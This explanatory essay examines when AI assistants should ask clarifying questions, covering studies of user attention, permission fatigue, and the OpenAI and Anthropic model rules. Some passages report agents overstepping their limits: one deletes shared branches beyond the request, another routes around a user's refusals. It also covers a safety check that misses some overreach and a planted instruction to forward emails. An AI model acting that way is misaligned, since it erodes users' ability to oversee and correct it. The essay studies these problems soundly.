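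The assistant could also present the three rules in random order. The app should do the shuffling, since models asked to choose at random sometimes follow their own preferences. In a survey, random order makes the effects of position roughly cancel out across many people. The director answers only once, so the first rule may still benefit from its position, although shuffling stops the model from choosing which rule that is.

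The options should also differ only in what the assistant wants to know. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. To find out, it shows its owner two movements, one low and one high, but only the low one ends with the dishes stacked. The owner wrongly concludes that the robot is still unsure about stacking. Habibian and colleagues designed questions that also show what the robot has already learned, and robots using them learned as quickly as those using standard methods. Similarly, if the date-order option included lapsed applications and the need option excluded them, the director might think she was also being asked about lapsed applications, or might decide about them without noticing.

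The assistant's third choice is to say what it would do and what it has left out:

> I would put the greatest need first and use waiting time to break ties, so the next flat would go to the mother living in her car. By application date, it would go to the couple who applied six years ago, and in a lottery it could go to anyone. I haven't considered mixed rules, such as reserving some flats for the people who have waited longest. Which rule do you want?

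The director can now see whom each rule would help and that other rules exist. But the first sentence is again a recommendation, and she may stop reading there and agree. Listing the mother before the couple also matters. The assistant can list only the interpretations it has thought of, so if the charity once promised priority to former tenants, the message won't include that.

Disclosing omitted readings is still more useful than promising to be neutral. A colleague who remembers the former tenants can read the message and notice that it omits them, but nobody can check a sentence such as "I have presented these options without bias" in the same way. In the giraffe test, Claude models made similar promises while their estimates moved towards the good cause.

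This third version takes the longest to read, and the assistant has to work out three different lists before writing it. That is reasonable when the answer decides who gets a home, but two buttons are enough if the director only has to choose between a spreadsheet and a PDF.

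## What answering questions does to a user's attention

The director still has to check the list before anyone gets a flat, and answering the assistant's question may make her check it less carefully, even if the question is well worded. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people who had answered an assistant's questions spent less time on its recommendations and accepted more of them, including faulty ones.

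### Two questions and a planted mistake

In the experiment, 180 participants each made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help. The decisions came from a set of six, which included choosing earbuds, an apartment and a restaurant for a group dinner. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the participant hadn't yet stated. In one part of the smart lock decision, the requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was whether participants would install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants got a recommendation immediately. The others first answered two questions, each about the preference in one of the three parts, and the assistant followed their answers.

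One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read that doing so would be free but that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistakes by comparing the recommendations with them. In a pilot with 21 people, only six identified a broken requirement and just one identified a statement that contradicted the assistant's sources, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. For people who answered questions, one mistake was in a part that a question had covered and the other was in the part that no question had covered.

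| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged: correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged: faulty recommendations | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted unchanged: fault in a part a question covered | – | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged: fault in the part no question covered | – | 43% |
| Planted mistakes that people pointed out | 38% | 30% |
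| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations than the other group, mostly when the mistake was in a part the questions had covered. When the mistake was elsewhere, they accepted 43% of faulty recommendations, close to the other group's 39%.

People who answered questions pointed out fewer mistakes, and they later said they had noticed fewer, 40% compared with 50%. Both differences could be due to chance, as could the difference in how often they opened the assistant's sources, so the experiment doesn't establish that questions made people miss more mistakes overall. The evidence is firmer within the group that answered questions, where people pointed out 23% of the mistakes in parts the questions had covered and 37% of the others. Some people also seem to have noticed a mistake and let it through. In about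 a quarter of the cases where people said they had noticed the mistake, they had kept the faulty paragraph. However, they said they had noticed it only after the experimenters had explained it, when it is easy to believe one saw it all along.

Trust in the assistant didn't differ reliably between the groups, even though 81% of the people who had answered questions agreed, when asked directly, that the questions had made them trust the final response more. Compared with the other group, they felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them, and they felt less need to double-check its plans.

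### The question or the better fit

People who answered questions also got recommendations that suited them better, because the assistant followed their stated preferences but chose at random for the other group. This gave them a good reason to accept more recommendations, and requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of answering questions and getting a personalized response.

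Zheng and colleagues think both the questions and the tailoring contributed. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the response may make the topic feel settled. A paragraph that fits the reader's taste may also look more careful than it is, even if the reader was never asked about that taste. Another experiment could separate these effects by adding a group whose preferences the assistant already knew and a group that answered questions but got a random choice. Timing began only when the recommendation appeared, so people may also have read faster because the questions had already made them think about the trade-offs.

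Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 points for faulty ones. So the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without making them much worse at telling good ones from bad. Whether that helps them depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10 of every 100 recommendations were faulty, at these rates users would accept about 13 or 14 more good ones without another round of changes, and one more bad one. If two-thirds were faulty, as in the experiment, they would accept about five more good ones and nine more bad ones. Real users might behave differently, because people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.

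Suppose the director tells the assistant to reorder the waiting list fairly and leave out anyone the charity has already housed. The assistant asks what "fairly" means, and she says to rank families by need. The new list has the mother from the car at the top, as the director expected, but the family in third place moved into one of the charity's flats in March. She might have noticed this mistake if she hadn't helped shape the list. Her answer shows that she chose the rule, but not that she checked whether the assistant followed her other instruction.

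### What a 97% approval rate means

Two questions per decision is not many. A coding agent can ask a developer for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. These are permission requests rather than clarifying questions, but they show what can happen when a system asks too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of such requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a mode that lets Claude make permission decisions itself, with safeguards that check actions before they run. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why new sessions on several plans would start in this mode.

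An approval rate that high doesn't show whether users read the requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them, almost the same as a user who approves everything without reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they are willing to object to some things. But a plan has many parts to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for changes, so the gap between 39% and 3% isn't a good measure of attention either.

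A better way to measure attention is to plant a request that a careful reader would refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing the text of one request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although part of the drop may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

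The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was promoting the alternative to manual approval. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approvals get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not reliably different. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become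 less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

Besides being frequent, requests are often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that requests typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. It gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

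People do better when requests are few and plainly worded. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action refused these seven 60% of the time. Each request described the action in ordinary language and gave the amount of money or the recipient, so people could tell what they were approving.

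### How many questions people will answer

Clarifying questions usually require more thought than a click on "allow", so people may tolerate fewer of them. In the experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues where people tried to match a reference image, the assistant could ask up to 15 questions per picture, and participants could stop whenever they liked. They answered a median of three, even though a good match could earn them a bonus.

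Participants might have tolerated more than three questions. They answered an average of 4.9 from the untrained model and 2.8 from the trained one, whose questions were more useful. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and participants and the model together wrote 267 words per picture, compared with 194 with the untrained model. But the rounds were shorter, averaging 440 seconds instead of 534.

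Most people don't seem to mind a few relevant questions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that it took extra effort. Many developers also want more relevant questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The figure was 66% among those who said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood a task, and 40% among the rest.

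A company that sets one threshold for asking questions will probably interrupt some users too often and others too rarely. In Wu and colleagues' study, developers also reported how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, while the kind of work explained only 2%. Independence isn't the same as tolerance for questions, so this evidence is indirect.

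### Asking only when the result would change

One way to ask fewer questions is to check first whether the choice of reading changes the answer. *CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) does this for questions about cancer genetics. Someone might ask how common mutations in the gene TP53 are in a type of lung cancer. The answer could count any mutation that alters the protein or only those that cut it short. It could cover every patient in the database or only those whose tumors were tested for mutations. CLARA calculates the figure under both readings and asks the user to choose only if the two figures differ by more than 10% of their average or by more than five percentage points.

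Most of the ambiguities did not matter by this standard, since 215 of 330 pairs of readings gave nearly the same figure. The definition of a mutation changed the result in 79 of 82 pairs, while the choice of which patients to count changed it in only 17 of 124. If a system had asked about every ambiguity, roughly two-thirds of its questions would have been needless.

Shukla and colleagues then tested CLARA on 120 questions written by language models. The answers to half of them depended on how the question was interpreted. CLARA asked for clarification on all 60 of these, but it also interrupted the user needlessly on 13 of the other 60. All 13 interruptions concerned which patients to count, where CLARA often failed to identify what the wording left open, so it asked as a precaution. Another version, which used only a statistical classifier to identify the ambiguity, interrupted needlessly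 just twice but missed one question whose answer depended on the interpretation.

| | Needed questions missed, out of 60 | Needless questions, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| CLARA | 0 | 13 |
| Classifier alone | 1 | 2 |
| Always ask | 0 | 60 |
| Never ask | 60 | 0 |

On these numbers, CLARA is the better choice if one misleading answer is worse than 11 needless questions. A researcher about to publish a figure would probably think so, but someone browsing the database might not. A single miss is also too little evidence to show which system would miss more in the long run. Shukla and colleagues warn that needless questions can also reduce safety, because users may start to ignore them. If the extra interruptions led users to click carelessly through just one of the 60 questions that mattered, CLARA's advantage would disappear.

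The designers also had to decide how large a difference matters. Their rule compares the gap between the two readings with their average, so CLARA asks when the readings give 4% and 4.5%, a gap of about 12%, but not when they give 40% and 43%. They describe the threshold as a practical tolerance, not a biological fact. A doctor planning a large trial might care more about the three-point gap than the half-point one.

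The charity's assistant can likewise put off its question when every reading gives the free flat to the same household. But it has compared the readings only on today's records. If it saves one reading as the rule for next month's list without telling the director, it has chosen between readings that may give different results on that list.

### Whose judgment an approval records

Designers sometimes want to reduce interruptions by learning from a user's earlier approvals. Salerno and colleagues caution against this, because people approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish as well as agreement. If the director clicks "yes" to date order four months in a row while she is on the phone, the assistant has no good evidence that she prefers it. A system that treats those clicks as her preference will stop asking, and she will have fewer chances to correct it.

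Anthropic's automatic check has a similar problem, because it must judge what the user has authorized. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, when the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The check is designed to block such actions, but in a test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, it let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized, sometimes because of an earlier approval of a similar action. Removing permission requests in this way still requires an interpretive judgment, which a second model now makes.

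Refusals can be unclear too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. He may have wanted to rule out the whole approach, while the agent treated each refusal as applying to one command.

People can pay attention and still approve an action they didn't request. In Yan's experiment, one of the seven actions beyond the user's request was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved the call, probably because they thought it was a good idea. An experimenter who counts all such approvals as lapses in attention will overstate how inattentive people are.

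A principal's answer to a clarifying question is usually better evidence of her judgment than a "yes" to a permission request, because she has to choose between readings. But it is evidence only about that choice. When the director picks need as the criterion, her answer doesn't cover how the assistant measured need, whether it included families who already have homes, or whether it should send the offer letters. The assistant could record the options she saw, what she chose and which parts of the list she later changed. If a household complained, the board could then see which decisions she had made herself.

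### Batches, standing instructions and drafts

The assistant can save the director's time by collecting its questions and asking them together. She then has to stop work only once, but she may answer questions that her first answer would have made unnecessary. If she chooses a lottery, the assistant doesn't need to know whether a car counts as a home. The assistant can also batch checks on a long job. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause for confirmation. It estimates the time the user will need to confirm the work, find any mistake, correct it and have the agent redo what followed. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these spaced checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

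As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose the assistant ranks 40 households one at a time, taking a minute for each. It makes one mistake, equally likely at any household, and every later placement is wrong until the director catches it. Each check takes her two minutes.

| When she checks | Her checking time | Average time to redo work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every household | 80 minutes | 1 minute | 81 minutes |
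| After every ten | 8 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Only at the end | 2 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

Checking after every ten households is the quickest of the three. But if a minute of her time is worth ten of the assistant's, a single check at the end is best, with a weighted total of 40.5 compared with 85.5 for checking after every ten. The example slightly overstates the benefit of late checks, because mistakes are harder to find in longer work. In an earlier study with eight people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants typically looked for errors by going through the whole history from the start.

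Standing instructions can prevent repeated questions if people are willing to commit to them. In another part of Yan's experiment, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but total time, including setting the rules, didn't fall reliably. People with rules blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% among those who decided on every action. Of the actions beyond the request that went through, people with rules had personally approved nine-tenths.

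Yan doesn't establish why they approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made the risks feel settled, as answering questions may have done in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Recruitment could also explain some of the difference, since Yan added people to the group with rules after the random assignment had ended.

Developers who do commit to standing rules often make them too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. The charity's director could make a similar mistake by writing "always put need first" after a month of emergencies, without thinking of the couple who have now waited six years. A narrower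 instruction would be better, such as "put households with no home first, and ask me if anyone else has waited more than five years". She could also give it an end date, so that the board has to reconsider it.

When the assistant can undo its work, it may not need to ask before starting. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without checking each edit, because developers can review the changes with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether the user can reverse an action, and reserve the strongest warnings for actions that are hard to undo. Users seem to want this too. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more independence, more than half of the answers called for clear limits, visible actions or reversible actions.

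A draft waiting list protects the charity only if the director reads it, and she may read it less carefully if the assistant has already asked her about need. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants run extra checks on the parts of a response they asked about, and prompt users to compare important details with their requirements. The assistant could check every household near the top against the charity's records of current tenants. Before sending the first offer, it could show the director the household's name, its current address and the reason it came first, and ask her to confirm all three.

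## Company rules on when a model should ask

The director can tell her assistant when to consult her, but the company that made the underlying model has already trained it to follow the company's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. A system like ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a small change to a rule about asking could lead to many more questions, or to many more guesses that users aren't told about.

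### How OpenAI's rule developed

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 the rule had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as quoted in his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the new wording, the model could also go ahead with an unclear request and tell the user what it had assumed.

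The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) told the model that when the user's intent was unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it could, while stating assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". A robust answer is presumably one that works under several readings, such as three copies of the waiting list, each in a different order. An agent that is unsure of the user's goals or values should be more cautious and try to avoid irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

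OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the general reason that, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This reasoning could support more questions or fewer, since a model with good judgment might notice more ambiguities but also resolve more of them correctly without asking.

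In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. According to the post, the model should still try to cover several readings of an ambiguous request, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. It should also check with the user when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. In 2025 OpenAI had already allowed the model to push back politely on requests that seemed to be against the user's interests.

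A check of this kind differs from a clarifying question because the instruction may already be clear. If the director writes "sort the list by date of application", the order is clear, but the assistant might still ask whether she realizes that a mother living in a car will be near the bottom. To decide when to check, the assistant has to judge which clear instructions a thoughtful person would regret.

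### When a question is one too many

OpenAI's 2025 text is most specific about questions the model shouldn't ask. The model should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and so avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". OpenAI also tells the model to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

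The assumption works well for most requests. Few people want an assistant to ask whether a birthday message should be friendly. But it works badly for "fairly", because average, reasonable people disagree about how to order a housing list. If the assistant estimates that six people in ten would put need first, it could treat that as the normal meaning and consider a question trivial, or it could treat the other four's disagreement as a good reason to ask. If it sorts by need without asking, it follows the preferences of an average person OpenAI told it to imagine, rather than the director's decision or purely its own taste.

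OpenAI's other reason for limiting questions was that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user" to approving everything, as seems to have happened to Anthropic's testers. Under the 2025 text, the model therefore settles the most important uncertainties at the start by agreeing with the user on what OpenAI calls a scope of autonomy. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop for clarification or approval. Every scope has a time limit, after which the model must stop until the user confirms a new one.

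The scope might let the assistant sort the waiting list and save a draft, but not contact any household. It might also require the assistant to ask before changing who gets the next flat, and expire on Friday. The director could agree to all of this in one reply, but the assistant would have drafted the terms.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and gives the dates, departure airport and hotel area. The model answer restates the plan and asks for corrections before booking anything. It says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, but it also includes a bullet point with a total budget of $4,000, which the user never mentioned, and doesn't mark it as an assumption. Because the message asks for both clarification and permission to book, a traveler in a hurry may say yes to the trip and approve the budget without considering it.

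### Stakes and reversibility

In 2025, OpenAI listed three situations in which the model should lean towards asking before taking any action that could have bad consequences. In the first, an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants. In the second, the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not". In the third, the instruction may not really come from the user, as when someone pastes in a web article that contains a hidden order to forward private emails.

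The model should also prefer actions that are easy to undo. When a user asks it to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters, OpenAI's preferred response is to offer to archive the emails instead and to show the user the newsletters before unsubscribing. Starting the task straight away counts as a violation. A safer plan can therefore reduce how much the assistant needs to ask, since it doesn't need to know exactly which emails matter if it won't delete any.

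These examples have fairly obvious answers. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the new examples in the 2026 version, which he thinks fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Asking is a difficult choice when the assistant is fairly sure of the user's meaning and a mistake would be annoying but not disastrous. "As appropriate" leaves the threshold in those cases to the model's training. The rule on when to ask is itself ambiguous, so the regress of clarification applies to the rules too. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the Spec. But the preamble is about OpenAI's broad goals, which are little help in deciding whether to interrupt a charity director at lunch with a question.

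### Applying the rules to the waiting list

OpenAI doesn't discuss housing lists, so this is an inference from its general rules. If the director wants only a draft spreadsheet, the 2025 rules would let the assistant choose an order and state its assumption at the top, or prepare a list for each reading. She can undo the choice by re-sorting the file. If the assistant can also send offer letters, it should ask before sending any, because a family that receives an offer may give up other housing.

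The 2025 rules also require the assistant to consider the purpose of the work and the plausible goals of everyone involved, including third parties. A housing charity's purpose suggests ordering the list by need. The third parties' goals conflict, since the couple who have waited six years would like date order and the mother would not. OpenAI gives no weights for these considerations, so two assistants could follow the same rules and produce different lists.

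The 2026 version is clearer about how the assistant must not use its guess. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise facts the person may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually choose as a choice she has made. So if the assistant predicts that the director would put need first after hearing about the mother, it should tell her about the mother and let her decide.

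That rule supports the weak claim for asking, because it keeps the assistant from acting on a theory of the director's better self. It supports the strong claim less, because the assistant still decides which overlooked facts to raise.

OpenAI also added guidance on using context, including past conversations and memories, to understand what people want. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model shouldn't infer that a user wants a particular perspective merely from what it thinks she wants to hear. Mowshowitz summarizes the wider advice as using what the model knows about a person without overgeneralizing. Suppose the director once snapped, "Stop asking me about file formats." An assistant that therefore didn't ask what "fairly" meant would be overgeneralizing.

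### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic published the full text of its constitution in January 2026. The summary in *Claude's new constitution* names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use those products. If the charity buys its assistant from a software company, the company is the operator and the director is only a user. She has authority over the charity's waiting list, but the assistant also takes into account what Anthropic and the software company want.

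Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters, such as medical advice or how to work with particular tools. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of more general forms of helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution. If Anthropic wrote a guideline on when to stop for confirmation before using a tool, it could override Claude's judgment about whether a question would help the director.

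Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's rules seem only slightly more definite about when to ask, because "ask when appropriate" depends on the model's judgment about as much as an appeal to good character would.

Anyone can reuse OpenAI's text or Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for any purpose without permission, so both may influence models beyond the companies' own products. A smaller developer could copy a rule about when to ask along with the rest of the text, and its customers would then get a threshold for clarifying questions that was set for another company's users.

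### Who can change the rule

OpenAI gives each of its rules one of five levels of authority, which determines who can override the rule. Rules that affect when a model asks clarifying questions have appeared at three of these levels.

| Level | Who can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody but OpenAI, by changing the rule | Stay within the agreed scope (October 2025) |
| User | Developers and users, explicitly | Control side effects (since October 2026) |
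| Guideline | Developers and users, explicitly or by implication | State assumptions and ask questions when appropriate (February 2025) |

The side-effects rule, which includes the preference for reversible actions, was at root level until the 2026 update. Mowshowitz was sad to see it demoted, but reports that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, the change made no practical difference because users could already authorize so much. The change does seem to matter in principle, because the director can now explicitly waive the rule itself, although the households are most at risk from a hasty offer letter.

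A guideline is even weaker, because the model can set it aside based on contextual cues or the user's history, even if no one tells it to. The director might then get fewer questions without having requested that.

Developers also rank above users. The software company may instruct the model to finish every task without follow-up questions, perhaps without the director's knowledge. Where that instruction conflicts with her request to be consulted, the instruction takes priority unless a higher rule requires the model to ask.

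Users can change some settings. OpenAI's 2025 text mentions an "auto-apply code" option in ChatGPT, which lets the model change code in a connected app directly. Claude Code has auto mode, standing rules for commands and the time limit on questions. These settings control what the agent may do without approval or how long it waits for an answer, but not how unsure it must be about what "fairly" means before it asks. To change that, the director has to write an instruction in plain words. This can work, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less when told that its user was busy, but she can't see what the new threshold is.

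### Whether the company should set it

When a company trains a model to ask at a certain level of doubt, it decides how bad a needless question is compared with a wrong guess, for every user who doesn't change the rule. In the earlier example, if asking loses 3 points and a wrong list loses 10, the assistant should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 3/10, or 30%. If a wrong list loses 30 points because a family spends the winter in a car, the assistant should ask when the chance is above 3/30, or 10%.

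Suppose the company sets the same 20% threshold for both charities. At a 25% chance of error, the model asks the first charity a question, and the charity gains 2.5 points but loses 3. At a 15% chance, the model doesn't ask the second charity, which would have gained 4.5 points for the same loss. The threshold is wrong for both charities, leaving the first 0.5 points worse off and the second 1.5.

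It may still be a sensible default. OpenAI argues that working everything out from broad principles each time would be impractical and would make its models less predictable. A director who knows that her assistant always asks before sending letters can plan around it. Most people probably never write instructions about clarifying questions, so somebody has to choose a default for them. Yan's experiment also suggested that users don't always protect themselves well when they set the rules.

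The households are another reason for a rule from outside. The model's questions interrupt only the director, but a wrong guess mostly harms the mother and the couple. A director who sets the threshold for asking to suit her own working day will therefore tend to set it too high.

But the company knows nothing about the charity. It can't know that the board meets on Thursday or that the next flat won't be free until spring, and it has no mandate to decide how a housing charity balances speed against care. OpenAI itself says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A threshold for asking is a much smaller matter, but it determines when the model acts on its own view of fairness without anyone checking it.

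OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. This argument is weaker for clarifying questions. Customers notice needless questions and may switch to a product that asks fewer, but they rarely notice when an assistant should have asked and didn't. Competition is therefore likely to discourage needless questions more reliably than silent guessing.

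Who decides when the assistant asks should probably depend on who would suffer from a mistake. The director should control how often the assistant interrupts her about a draft, and a plain setting would serve her better than a sentence buried in her instructions. There is a good case for requiring the assistant to ask before it does something irreversible to people outside the conversation, such as sending an offer letter, even if she has casually told it to "stop asking me things." The charity's board could set that requirement instead of the AI company, if the software let it.

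Companies could also publish how often their models ask, ask needlessly, and guess wrong in different kinds of work. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in the tests of chat and research assistants, models often answered ambiguous questions without asking. Without these figures, a charity comparing two assistants can't tell from the companies' rules which one would have asked what "fairly" meant.
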